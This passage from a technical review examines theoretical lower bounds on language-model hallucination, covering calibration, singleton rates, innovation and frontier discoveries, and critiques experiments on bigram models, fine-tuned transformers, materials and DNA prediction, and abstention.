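The proof has two cases. If the model spreads its innovation so thinly that no unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of it, the true statements get at most K/(K + 1) in total, and the rest goes to falsehoods. If some statement gets more than 1/(K + 1), that statement alone satisfies the bound, unless it is true. However, the guaranteed rate is very low. For the model with 30% innovation and 144 million facts, it is one hallucination in 480 million outputs.

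Innovation is also easier to measure than calibration. A developer can generate statements and check whether they occur in the training text, without estimating anything about the source. Das and Srivastava tried this on small models that predict each word from the previous few. With invented biographical records, every innovation was a hallucination, which they acknowledge is expected for data with so little structure.

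They then trained such models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a person and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak support for the theory, because the judges were detecting garbled text rather than plausible falsehoods. Models that use fewer preceding words produce text that is both more novel and more garbled, so the two rates would rise together anyway.

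### Calibration as one source of innovation

A perfectly calibrated model must innovate if its training text is missing any fact. Such a model gives each statement the average source probability of the statements in its bin. If a bin contains an unseen fact, that average is above zero, so the model has some chance of producing the fact. Calibration is therefore one way to guarantee innovation, which is the more direct cause of the errors. Kalai and Vempala's proof uses calibration only to show that g(U) is large.

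But innovation explains less than calibration does. If nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, a model that makes unseen statements will unsurprisingly make false ones. It is harder to explain why a model trained only on true statements makes unseen ones at all, and how often, but calibration explains this for base models. Cross-entropy training favours giving unseen statements about as much probability as the source does, so the innovation rate should be close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Without calibration, the singleton rate no longer predicts how much a model innovates.

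Chatbots can hallucinate for different reasons. Post-training may make a model overconfident without reducing how often it states things it never saw, perhaps because benchmarks reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. In that case, the errors continue even though the model has lost the calibration that originally explained them.

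## What if unseen facts can be partly guessed?

The lower bounds come close to the singleton rate only if nothing in the training text makes some unseen statements much more likely to be true than others. Kalai and Vempala call this assumption regularity and describe it as the most important one in their model. It is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for subjects where a rule, a habit or a related fact makes some unseen statements much better guesses than others.

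### Lunches and inequalities

Kalai and Vempala ask how making up a book title differs from making up the inequality 17 < 124,398, if nobody has written either before. People know that they can produce new inequalities by following a rule, and that no rule produces the titles of existing books.

Suppose a training text consists of a million true inequalities between different whole numbers up to a million, picked at random. There are about 500 billion to choose from, so almost every inequality in the text appears only once. The singleton rate and the missing mass are both close to 100%. Yet a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can reproduce the source distribution exactly. It would then be perfectly calibrated and never state a falsehood.

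This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the correction it subtracts, 3r × e^(−s)/δ, is now very large. Half of all such inequalities are true, so there is one falsehood for every fact and e^(−s) is 1. An unseen inequality that follows the rule is certainly true, which makes it twice as likely to be true as the average one, so r is 2. At 99% confidence the correction is 600, so the bound gives no information.

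In the earlier lunch example r was also 2, but the correction was only 0.0006, so r alone doesn't measure how easy the unseen facts are to guess. That depends on the highest chance any unseen statement has of being true, which is at most r × e^(−s). This chance is one in a million for the lunches and 1 for the inequalities.

Errors on systematic facts must therefore have another cause, such as a model too weak to represent the rule. Kalai and Vempala note that people often call such errors reasoning or arithmetic mistakes instead of hallucinations.

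Whether a fact is arbitrary also depends on what else is in the training text. Some countries issue identity numbers that begin with the holder's date of birth. If the text contains a person's number and explains the format, that person's birthday is not arbitrary, even if no sentence states it.

### One predictable eater

Suppose the 144 million lunches in the earlier example belong to 400,000 people over 360 dates. Each lunch is still one of 1,000 dishes at one of 1,000 restaurants, and the training text still covers about half of the lunches. The only clue in the earlier example was that each lunch in the text rules out its alternatives, which raised r from 1 to 2.

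The theorem's correction rises much further when people have habits. The table shows how the correction changes if the training text reveals a habit of just one person, and how often a model would be wrong about that person's unseen lunches if it gave each description its correct chance of being true.

| Habit revealed by the text | Chance of the likeliest description | Model's error rate for this person | r | Correction subtracted from the floor |
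|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Always the same restaurant | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| Same restaurant, one of ten dishes | 1 in 10 | 90% | 200,000 | 60 |
| Same lunch on 60% of days, otherwise random | 60% | 64% | 1.2 million | 360 |
| Same lunch every day | 100% | 0% | 2 million | 600 |

The error rate in the fourth row is higher than 40% because the model states the usual lunch only 60% of the time. It is right in 60% of those cases, so 36% of its statements are true. A model that always stated the usual lunch would be right more often, but it would predict the text less well.

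A correction of 0.6 removes the guarantee because it exceeds the singleton rate of 0.5. One person who always goes to the same restaurant makes the theorem uninformative about all 144 million lunches, because r depends on the most guessable unseen statement, no matter how rarely that statement comes up.

The hallucination rate itself barely changes. Even if each of the 400,000 people were loyal to one restaurant, any model would be wrong, on average, in at least 99.9% of its statements about unseen lunches. The guarantee fails mainly because of the factor 3/δ, as it did for birthdays.

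Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that predictable eaters make r "prohibitively large". Their remedy is to leave people who eat the same lunch every day out of Y, the set of statements the theorem covers. If such people account for a tenth of the lunches, singletons about everyone else make up 45% of all statements, and the floor on a calibrated model's hallucination rate is just under 45%. This is close to the true rate, since a model that has learned the habits makes no errors about those people and keeps guessing about everyone else. But whoever applies the theorem has to know which people to leave out.

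This remedy is less suitable for people who are only partly predictable. Das and Srivastava's bound weakens less in these cases because it starts from a model's innovation rate, the share of its output that is absent from the training text. When r is 2,000, at least 80% of this new output must be false, with 99% confidence. A model that describes unseen lunches half of the time would therefore hallucinate in at least 40% of its output. For the person with ten favourite dishes, though, the theorem gives no guarantee at 99% or even 80% confidence.

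Das and Srivastava write that, under regularity, a model can only "scatter or spike" its probability on unseen statements, and neither helps it avoid falsehoods. But if a person eats predictably, the model can safely concentrate probability on an unseen statement about their meals. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect models to hallucinate less if there are many such people.

### Few possible answers

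Some facts are easy to guess because there are few possible answers. In the 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, the training text contains no clues about a missing answer, but a guess can still be right by luck.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, and we ignore the terms that shrink as the training text grows. For birthdays, the theorem's lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate is 19.5%, and the best algorithm described in the paper hallucinates at most 19.9% of the time. If the question is only about the month of birth, that upper bound falls to 18.3%, because one guess in twelve is right. The lower bound falls to 1.8%, because the theorem subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers from the singleton rate, and there are now only 11 wrong answers.

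As in the restaurant example, better guessing weakens the guarantee much more than it improves the model's accuracy. A model that knew only the month of someone's birthday would still get the day wrong about 29 times in 30. So a model is usually still likely to hallucinate a mildly systematic fact, even if the theorem no longer proves it.

### Overlapping facts and longer documents

Regularity also fails when one statement implies another. In Kalai and Vempala's example, Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant called Salumeria last Tuesday, which implies that Wilkins has eaten at Salumeria. Even if the training text contains only the first statement, anyone who has read it knows that the second is true.

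Vague statements are also easier to guess without such a clue. In the random lunch world, the text omits about 180 of each person's lunches. There is a 16% chance that at least one of these was at a particular restaurant, while a full description of a given lunch has a one in a million chance of being right. The bound can still apply if Y contains only full descriptions, but then it doesn't limit how often the model makes vague statements or whether they are true.

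Documents with several facts cause a related problem. Suppose one training document gives Ana's birthday and another gives Ben's. A model can combine them into a new document that states both birthdays correctly, even though that document is not in the training text. If we treated every combination of facts as a separate statement, nearly all long documents would be singletons, and the singleton rate would greatly overstate how often a model has to guess. Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts could make hallucination rarer than the bound implies, and this is one way that could happen.

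Including several facts in one text has the opposite effect and raises the error rate, because a single falsehood makes the whole text an error. If each of five facts in a biography has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the biography has a 67% chance of containing an error. Which effect is stronger depends on how many of the facts the model has seen and how closely they are related.

### A frontier of plausible statements

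Scientific conjectures are an important case between lunches and inequalities, because the evidence can favour a conjecture without settling whether it is true. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend Kalai and Vempala's model to cover them by dividing the unseen statements into two sets:

- C, the frontier, contains statements whose chance of being true, given the training text, lies between α and β.
- R contains all other unseen statements, and the original regularity and sparsity assumptions still apply to them.

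Both α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1. A statement counts as known if the training text settles it. A discovery is a true statement that the training text doesn't contain, and nearly all discoveries come from C.

Let γ, which is no longer a failure probability, be the expected share of the model's frontier output that is true. Then

expected discoveries / expected frontier falsehoods = γ/(1 − γ)

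This ratio of discoveries to frontier falsehoods must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The model makes one discovery for every frontier falsehood if γ is one half, and one for every nine if γ is one tenth.

The formula follows directly from the definition of γ. The substantive assumption is that β is below 1, meaning that the training text never establishes with certainty whether a frontier statement is true. A model that could run an experiment or check a proof would have more information and could discard false conjectures before stating them. Das and Srivastava similarly suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

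The exchange rate also leaves out the falsehoods in R. For the person who eats a usual lunch on 60% of days, that lunch is on the frontier and every other description is in R. A model that predicts well names the usual lunch in 60% of its statements about this person's unseen lunches, and 60% of those statements are true. It makes 1.5 discoveries per falsehood on the frontier, but only 0.56 per falsehood when those in R are also counted.

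The share of unseen output that falls in R is the frontier leakage, ρ. In this example it is 40%. In general, the probability that a model states a discovery is essentially

γ × (1 − ρ) × g(U)

where g(U) is the innovation rate, as before. Since calibration ties g(U) to the missing mass, Uzunoglu and colleagues can limit discovery in terms of the singleton rate GT. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discovery rate is at most

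β × (GT + Mis + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

and at least

α × (1 − ρ) × (GT − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N))

The expression in the last brackets is Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination. Both limits also require that no calibration bin contains both a frontier statement and a statement from the training text. This requirement is restrictive because a model may give a very good conjecture nearly the same probability as a known fact.

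Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.6, ρ is 0.3 and the singleton rate is 0.5. If the model is calibrated and the other corrections are negligible, its discovery rate lies between 7% and 30%. Halving the singleton rate halves both limits, to 3.5% and 15%. A discovery rate of 10% is possible in both cases, so the theorem doesn't prove that more singletons lead to more discoveries. To predict an increase, we also have to assume that γ and ρ stay roughly the same.

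### Experiments on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

In the first task, the model had to propose the chemical formula of a material. The prompt gave the elements in the material, some target properties such as stability, and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element occupied each position. The materials used for training came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and those used for testing first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the second task, the model saw a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find a single edit that would change gene-regulating activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. That dataset came out in October 2024,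 after both models' original training data cutoffs.

At each singleton rate, the researchers first trained the models on three separate samples of 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA examples. They then continued training on 4,000 examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had access to the correct answers. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded material or edit. This test is strict, since a different material might also have the requested properties, and it measures rediscovery, because scientists already knew the answers.

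Discovery rose with the singleton rate for both models in both tasks. This held after each stage of training, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. The table gives the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within sixteen attempts after both stages.

| Prompt | Singleton rate 0 | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the atoms' positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without the atoms' positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

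The total gain is about the same in both rows (6.5 and 6.7 percentage points), so the positions don't explain the trend. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range, although both of the theorem's limits rise linearly. Letting the model reason for longer increased discovery at every singleton rate but didn't remove the trend.

The amount of information in the prompt affected the results more than the singleton rate did. At a singleton rate of 100%, the model found 13.9% of the materials when given only their elements, 27.8% when given the full description, and 97.3% when the prompt also included all of Claude's reasoning. The average number of different formulas among its sixteen attempts fell from 13.7 with only the elements to 1.4 with the reasoning. Both changes are what one would expect if better clues made the model's best guesses more likely to be true.

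### More discoveries and more falsehoods

The theory predicts that a higher singleton rate increases both hallucination and discovery, because the model gives more probability to everything unseen. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the same 2024 database as the training set. Both discoveries and falsehoods became more common as the singleton rate rose. On prompts from the training set, where the correct answer could never count as new, all the additional unseen output was false.

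On the 2025 materials, however, falsehoods became less common as discoveries increased. At every singleton rate, between 98% and 99% of the model's output there was absent from the training set, so that share had almost no room to grow. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the source. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the mix of elements in the 2025 materials was about thirteen times as far from the mix in the training sets as that of the held-out 2024 materials was. The theorem applies only to the source of the training text, so it doesn't cover the newer materials.

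This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the theoretical case for the main result on materials, which comes from the 2025 set. If g(U) stayed constant and discovery rose, then γ × (1 − ρ) must have risen. The researchers estimated the leakage ρ by counting false formulas that appeared only once in sixteen attempts, and found no significant trend, which leaves a rise in γ. On the newer materials, the models trained on more singletons seem to have made better guesses rather than more guesses, an improvement that the theorem permits but doesn't explain.

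### Two checks on the explanation

A training set with more singletons usually covers more chemical systems (combinations of elements), and this variety could itself help a model. To separate the two effects, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 materials that all covered the same 5,000 chemical systems but had singleton rates from 0 to 40%. Discovery still increased with the singleton rate.

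This rules out the number of systems as the sole explanation, but the sets also differed in how many materials each system had. At a singleton rate of 0, each system had two materials. At 40%, 4,000 systems had one material each, and the remaining 1,000 had six each. The models might therefore have learned how a formula depends on the requested properties by seeing more materials from the same system.

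In the second check, gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage materials three or five times instead of once. Discovery then stayed roughly flat as the singleton rate rose, whereas it had increased after a single pass. Repetition helped at low singleton rates, but a single pass worked best at high ones. Calibration error, which had stayed nearly constant after one pass, rose with the singleton rate after repeated training.

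This result is consistent with the theory, because a larger calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum of discovery. But it also raises the maximum, so the theorem doesn't predict a flat line. Repetition may have made the models memorise individual examples and learn less about the patterns that connect them, which would reduce discovery and worsen calibration.

### Counting chemical systems instead of facts

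The singleton rate in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a material a singleton if no other material in the training set consists of the same elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a set that contains each once has no singletons by this definition but two by the theorem's. If every material in a training set is different, the theorem's singleton rate is 100%, whatever rate the researchers chose. In the DNA task, a sequence is a singleton if it shares at most 150 bases with any other.

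Counting by similarity is valid because the Good–Turing estimator extends to such counts. Das and Srivastava tried a comparable count on their customer reviews, treating an output as new only if its meaning was far enough from that of every training review. The rate of new outputs under this definition also closely followed the share of outputs that judges rejected.

For materials, though, such a count estimates how often the next material will come from an unseen chemical system. The prompt already names the system, so the model never has to guess it. The researchers also chose the examples to produce each singleton rate, but Good–Turing requires independent draws from the source. The rate they varied therefore doesn't measure how many correct formulas are missing from the training set.

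The results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that a model guesses unseen answers better after training on more varied examples. In a further experiment, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on a fixed set of 4,000 materials and 4,000 DNA examples, and varied the singleton rate only among the DNA examples. Discovery of materials generally increased with that rate, though not at every step. Changing the DNA examples doesn't change which materials are missing from the training set, so the missing mass of materials can't explain this increase.

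## Do experiments find more falsehoods when more facts appear once?

Experiments on small models mostly find more falsehoods when more of the training facts appear only once. Miao and Kearns found this when they varied how often facts repeat in a training set. But if the training set's size is fixed, raising the share of facts that appear once also gives the model more facts to learn and fewer mentions of each. That alone could cause errors, even about facts that are in the training text.

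To test this, researchers need to know how often each fact appears in the training set. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well models state and check facts, notes that it is hard to estimate how often a particular fact appears in a modern corpus, even with full access to the data. Its experiments therefore use invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Most of the relevant studies do something similar.

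### Film facts in a bigram model

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained these models on real facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact is a sequence of six items: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year.

To control the singleton rate, they gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution whose density at x is proportional to 1/x^(γ+1) above some minimum. If γ is large, most facts get a similar number of copies, and if it is small, a few facts get most of the copies. They then sampled 10,000 training examples from these copies, trained a model on them and had it generate new lists. A list counted as a hallucination only if it was absent from the full set of true facts, so true lists missing from the training sample didn't count.

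The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. In an early, February 2025 version of the study, Miao and Kearns also tried other distributions. Another heavy-tailed distribution, Zipf, gave similar results. With Gaussian and Poisson distributions, the singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90%, and the hallucination rate hardly varied with it.

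This narrow range is expected because the Gaussian and Poisson distributions give most facts similar numbers of copies. The early experiments drew 5,000 examples from 20,000 facts, so if all the facts were equally common, the expected singleton rate would be about e^(−5,000/20,000), or 78%. The Gaussian and Poisson results are weak evidence against the trend because they cover so little of the range of singleton rates.

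A more serious difficulty is that a bigram model makes errors unrelated to missing facts. Suppose a training set mentions only two films, both dramas, one from 1994 and one from 2003, with nothing else in common. The model reproduces the first five items correctly, but it predicts the year from "drama" alone, so it sometimes gives one film the other's year. The table shows how often this happens.

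| Mentions of the two films | Singleton rate | Lists with the wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 9 and 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 and 5 | 0% | 50% |

The number of errors here depends on how evenly the mentions are divided. The first three rows seem to confirm the theory, but the last row has no singletons and as many errors as the third. If these are the only two films in the source, the missing mass is also zero in every row. A Pareto distribution changes both the singleton rate and how evenly the mentions are divided at the same time.

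Miao and Kearns similarly explain that when a few facts dominate, the model memorises their transitions more strongly. They also found that models that use more than one previous item generally hallucinate less, other things being equal. This suggests that a good part of the errors occur because the model doesn't use earlier items, although they report that the trend with the singleton rate persisted in models that do.

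### How the results compare with the bound

If the first theorem's assumptions held, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 10,000 examples that were all singletons would hallucinate at least 94% of the time. The bound is six percentage points below 100% because of the sampling term at 99% confidence. The sparsity term is tiny because the six kinds of item allow a vast number of false combinations.

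The bigram models hallucinated about half as often as that. This is consistent with the theorem if their miscalibration was at least 0.44, which is plausible. When every training example is a singleton, nearly everything the source produces next will be new, but about half of the models' output was true, and most of that must have been repeated from the training set. In the early version, before anyone had tried to change the miscalibration, it was low when the singleton rate was low and higher when the rate was high.

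The results are compatible with the bound but hardly test it, because a model whose miscalibration equals the singleton rate could satisfy the inequality without hallucinating at all. Miao and Kearns therefore treat the bound as a guide to what should raise or lower hallucination. The experiments give evidence on whether actual error rates rise and fall with the lower bound, which no theorem guarantees.

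Measuring miscalibration requires the true distribution, which is available in an experiment but not to the developer of a real model. Miao and Kearns therefore propose an empirical form of the bound that uses a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. In outline it is

hallucination rate ≳ singleton rate − a term that grows with the KL divergence

where ≳ means "roughly at least". For two distributions P and Q over bins of statements, the KL divergence is

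KL(P, Q) = Σ P(B) × ln(P(B)/Q(B))

If P puts 60% and 40% on two bins and Q puts 70% and 30%, the KL divergence is 0.023. Pinsker's inequality gives a good mathematical reason for the substitution, because it states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). In this example that limit is 0.106, and the actual distance is 0.1. Subtracting √(KL/2) instead of the miscalibration would therefore give a valid but slightly weaker bound, as long as one of the two distributions is the true source.

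The guarantee no longer holds if divergence is measured against the frequencies in the training sample instead of those in the source. A model that recites its training text in the right proportions then has zero divergence and never hallucinates, however high the singleton rate, so the inequality is false for that model. The inequality may still be a useful approximation for models that memorise less, but that has to be tested. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients in the relationship were unstable, so a developer couldn't use one model's formula to forecast another's hallucination rate.

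### From film lists to language models

The early version also tested Gemini, Google's language model, without training it. Miao and Kearns generated a million statements, each about an invented person who finds a secret message in a cave. Each statement ends with the message, a random string of 16 bytes. They put more than a thousand of these statements in the prompt and had Gemini produce more. Over 100 rounds, Gemini hallucinated more as the singleton rate in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%.

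The theorem applies to this experiment because it covers any procedure that turns a sample into a distribution, including reading a prompt. But there are 2^128 possible messages, so a new statement has practically no chance of being among the million true ones. The test therefore measures how often the model copies a statement from its prompt instead of inventing one, and a prompt full of repeated statements plausibly encourages copying. In the terms Das and Srivastava later introduced, the hallucination rate here is the innovation rate.

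For the final version, which PNAS published in February 2026, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two 2019 models, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and hallucination again tended to rise with the singleton rate. This is better evidence than the bigram results because a transformer can use all the preceding text, so it need not confuse two people who share an employer.

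PNAS lists the study's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. They are well placed to judge whether an experiment fits their theorem, but they also have an interest in the result. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues cite the study as the empirical follow-up on singleton rates and calibration.

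Fine-tuning adds a complication, because every invented biography is new to a pretrained model. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, which found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and that hallucination increases roughly linearly as they learn them. A fine-tuning set with more singletons usually covers more people, and so contains more new facts. Those new facts could increase hallucination regardless of the missing mass.

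### Seeing a fact is not the same as learning it

The theorems allow for a model that has learned every fact that appears once in its training data. Real training is less efficient, as Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. Each time a person came up, a program wrote a new biography from varying sentence templates. They tested the model on wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

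Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned the overall frequency of each answer, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at about the level of someone who knew those frequencies but nothing about individuals. After this plateau, it began to learn who had studied where.

During the apparent standstill, the network was developing the attention patterns it needs to look up a person by name. When the researchers restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had passed this phase, the standstill disappeared. Without this change, its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One explanation they consider is that a model may need several biographies of the same person to have enough statistical evidence that the answers depend on the person.

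If a singleton experiment raises the singleton rate while keeping the number of training examples fixed, the training set covers more people and mentions each of them less often. By Zucchet and colleagues' account, the model would then take longer to learn about anyone, and would make errors about people in the training set as well as people missing from it. The theorems' lower bound comes only from errors about the missing people. An overall hallucination rate includes both kinds of error, so both can make it rise with the singleton rate.

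Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people it had never seen. Its predictions about them became overconfident at the same time as it started to learn about the people in its training data, though it remained less confident than about people it had learned about. They say hallucination begins at this point. Under the theorems' definition it begins earlier, since a model that guesses a stranger's birthday from overall frequencies is also nearly always wrong. Miscalibration does begin at this point, so we shouldn't assume that a small transformer stays calibrated about strangers merely because its training objective favours it. The study didn't measure singleton rates, so it doesn't test the bound directly.

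Models can make frequent errors about facts they have seen in training. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of increasing size on a structured collection of facts. They counted a hallucination only when the correct answer appeared word for word in the training set, so missing facts played no part in their results. Reducing the hallucination rate to 5% or less still took a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered best for a given amount of computing.

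The models of Miao and Kearns are small by current standards, so they may well have made many errors of this kind, but the total doesn't show how many. It would help to report separate error rates for people the model saw several times, once and never, because the theory predicts an unavoidable error rate only for the last group.

### Repeating some of the examples

Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination without changing which facts the training set contains. Since miscalibration reduces the theorem's lower bound, they deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving some training examples extra weight, which they call upweighting.

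These bigram experiments used 5,000 examples and doubled the weight of a growing number of them, starting with 312. Miscalibration jumped at the first step and stayed high, then fell back as the number approached 5,000, because doubling the weight of every example leaves the proportions unchanged. Hallucination moved in the opposite direction, dropping by as much as half, with the largest reductions in sets with many singletons.

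A drop of half is surprisingly large if each chosen example received only one extra copy. In the two-film example, mentioning one film twice instead of once lowers the error rate only from 50% to 44%. The early version's pseudocode may explain the difference, because it adds 1 to quantities that it labels as counts in one place and as probabilities in another. Adding 1 to a probability gives an example far more weight than a second copy would.

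In their test on language models, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, the smallest T5 model. This cut hallucination by about 40% at a singleton rate of 27.65%. Based on results like this, they argue that developers should reconsider removing all duplicates from training data, and might deliberately put some back during post-training.

The GPT-2 results don't support such a general recommendation. Repetition early in training cut hallucination by 8–10% in those models, but late repetition raised it. The paper's significance tests cover only the change in miscalibration, so it is also hard to judge how much of the 8–10% reduction in hallucination could be due to chance.

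The GPT-2 result is consistent with the theorem, because a model can also become miscalibrated by growing more confident in false statements. The 40% reduction therefore depends on where the extra probability went, which the bound can't predict.

Forgetting might explain GPT-2's case, since a model that spends the end of its training on 5% of the examples might lose the rest. Zucchet and colleagues saw old knowledge collapse within a few hundred steps when they fine-tuned their model on new people, but not when they fine-tuned it on a subset of the people it already knew. The second case is much closer to late repetition.

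Their work better suggests why early repetition might help. When they let some people appear more often than others, the model got through the standstill sooner but learned the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this tradeoff, and the model learned more in the end. Early repetition similarly concentrates training on a few examples at first and leaves time for the rest. The analogy is loose, though, because GPT-2 was already pretrained and presumably had the lookup mechanism.

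Guo and Li show another way emphasising true statements can backfire. They trained tiny transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to tell 15,145 random strings from all other strings of the same length. When they increased the penalty for rejecting a true string, the networks recognised more true strings but also accepted many more false ones. Past a certain point, small gains in recall brought large increases in false acceptances. Their networks judged strings instead of generating text, so this is only a possible explanation for GPT-2's behaviour.

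### Was the singleton rate really fixed?

Miao and Kearns describe the upweighting experiments as varying miscalibration while the singleton rate stays the same, but an example that a model sees ten times is literally no longer a singleton. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 2,765 of them singletons, and somebody repeats 500 random examples until each appears ten times. About 138 of the 500 were singletons, so the enlarged set has 14,500 examples and about 2,627 singletons. The singleton rate falls by about a third, from 28% to 18%.

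Whether to use the old rate or the new one depends on the purpose. The old rate, 27.65%, is still the right estimate of the missing mass, because artificial copies aren't independent draws from the source. The theorem treats the repetition as part of the training procedure, so the lower bound can fall only if the model becomes miscalibrated with respect to the source. In this sense, Miao and Kearns are right to call the rate fixed.

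The singleton rate in the text that the model actually reads is 18%. From this rate alone, one might predict that hallucination would fall by about a third, which isn't far from the 40% fall in T5-Small. Repetition and miscalibration are two accounts of the same change, since a model that matches the altered text no longer matches the source. So the experiment can't show that miscalibration reduces hallucination independently of how often examples repeat. The GPT-2 results are hard to explain by either account, because late repetition also lowers the singleton rate in the text that GPT-2 reads.

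Hallucination might also fall because the model mentions rarely seen subjects less often. In the two-film example, a model that has seen one film nine times and the other once makes fewer errors mainly because it seldom mentions the second film. Likewise, a model that has seen 5% of its biographies ten times may write about those people more often, which would lower its hallucination rate even if it had learned nothing new about anybody else.

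### Larger models and real corpora

In the short research note *Thoughts on the monofact rate* (August 2025), David Demitri Africa welcomed the study's link between a property of the data and the behaviour of the model, but also listed its weaknesses. The experiments had used "basically toy" n-gram models and a 2020 model with 220 million parameters, and Africa recommended trying bigger models.

The only test on a much larger model appears to be the materials experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues, which used the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. Falsehoods rose with the singleton rate only on materials from the same source as the training set. The experiment counted chemical systems instead of individual facts, so it tests a related claim and isn't a replication.

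Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining doesn't change these results for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to recognise 10,000 random identifiers or 10,000 real book numbers. It started closer to a good solution than a network trained from scratch and learned much faster, but its tradeoff between memory and errors stayed close to the theoretical limit and was about the same for both kinds of number. The experiment tested the effect of limited memory, not of singletons, but it suggests that a pretrained model has no special advantage with facts that follow no pattern.

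As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Miao and Kearns on larger language models, or an experiment that varies the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning can't fully replace such an experiment, because the theorems describe a model that learned its probabilities from the whole text in question, while a fine-tuned model also retains what it learned earlier. A direct test would require pretraining several models on corpora that have the same number of examples but differ in how often facts repeat, which is expensive at any realistic size.

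## Can a model escape by abstaining or by being miscalibrated?

Repeating training examples miscalibrates a model indirectly, and with GPT-2 it sometimes increased hallucination. A more direct way is to have the model say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. The theorems allow for this, because the resulting miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate they guarantee. In the 2025 theorem, this miscalibration is measured by δ, the gap between how often the model and the source give responses above the threshold.

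### Four miscalibrated models

Suppose a source answers every question about people's birthdays, and 20% of the questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. That reply is its only response above the threshold, so δ is the share of training prompts that get an answer instead. If the training data never contains that reply, δ is 1.

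A model that only copies random texts from its training data also makes no errors. It doesn't respond to prompts, so the version of the theorem without prompts applies. Each text it copies has a probability of at least 1/N, where N is the number of training texts. This is above the threshold as long as there are more possible errors than training texts. Texts in the training data make up all of the model's output and 80% of the source's, so δ is 0.2, which is the missing mass.

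A more useful model looks up each birthday in the training text and outputs "I don't know" if it isn't there. The responses above the threshold are the birthdays in the text and "I don't know" for everyone else. The model always gives one of these responses and the source does so 80% of the time, so δ is again 0.2.

If the lookup model instead gives a single wrong date for each missing person, it resembles the overconfident chatbot described earlier. Its δ is still 0.2, but it is wrong 20% of the time.

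The table compares these models with a calibrated one that spreads its guesses evenly over the year.

| Model | Response about missing people | δ | Theorem's lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies its training text | Never mentions them | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks answers up, otherwise abstains | "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
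| Looks answers up, otherwise bets on one wrong date | A false date | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Looks answers up, otherwise spreads its guesses | A random date | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |

By the theorem, a model that can't tell which dates are right for the missing people can have an error rate of zero only if its miscalibration δ is at least about 0.195. The lookup model that abstains is therefore about as close to calibrated as an error-free model can be here. A model that abstains on half of the missing birthdays and guesses the rest has a δ of 0.1 and is wrong about 10% of the time.

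For facts like these, a model must therefore be miscalibrated to avoid errors, but the model that bets on wrong dates shows that miscalibration isn't sufficient. The value of δ depends on how much probability the model has moved away from what the source would produce, not on whether that probability went to "I don't know" or to a falsehood.

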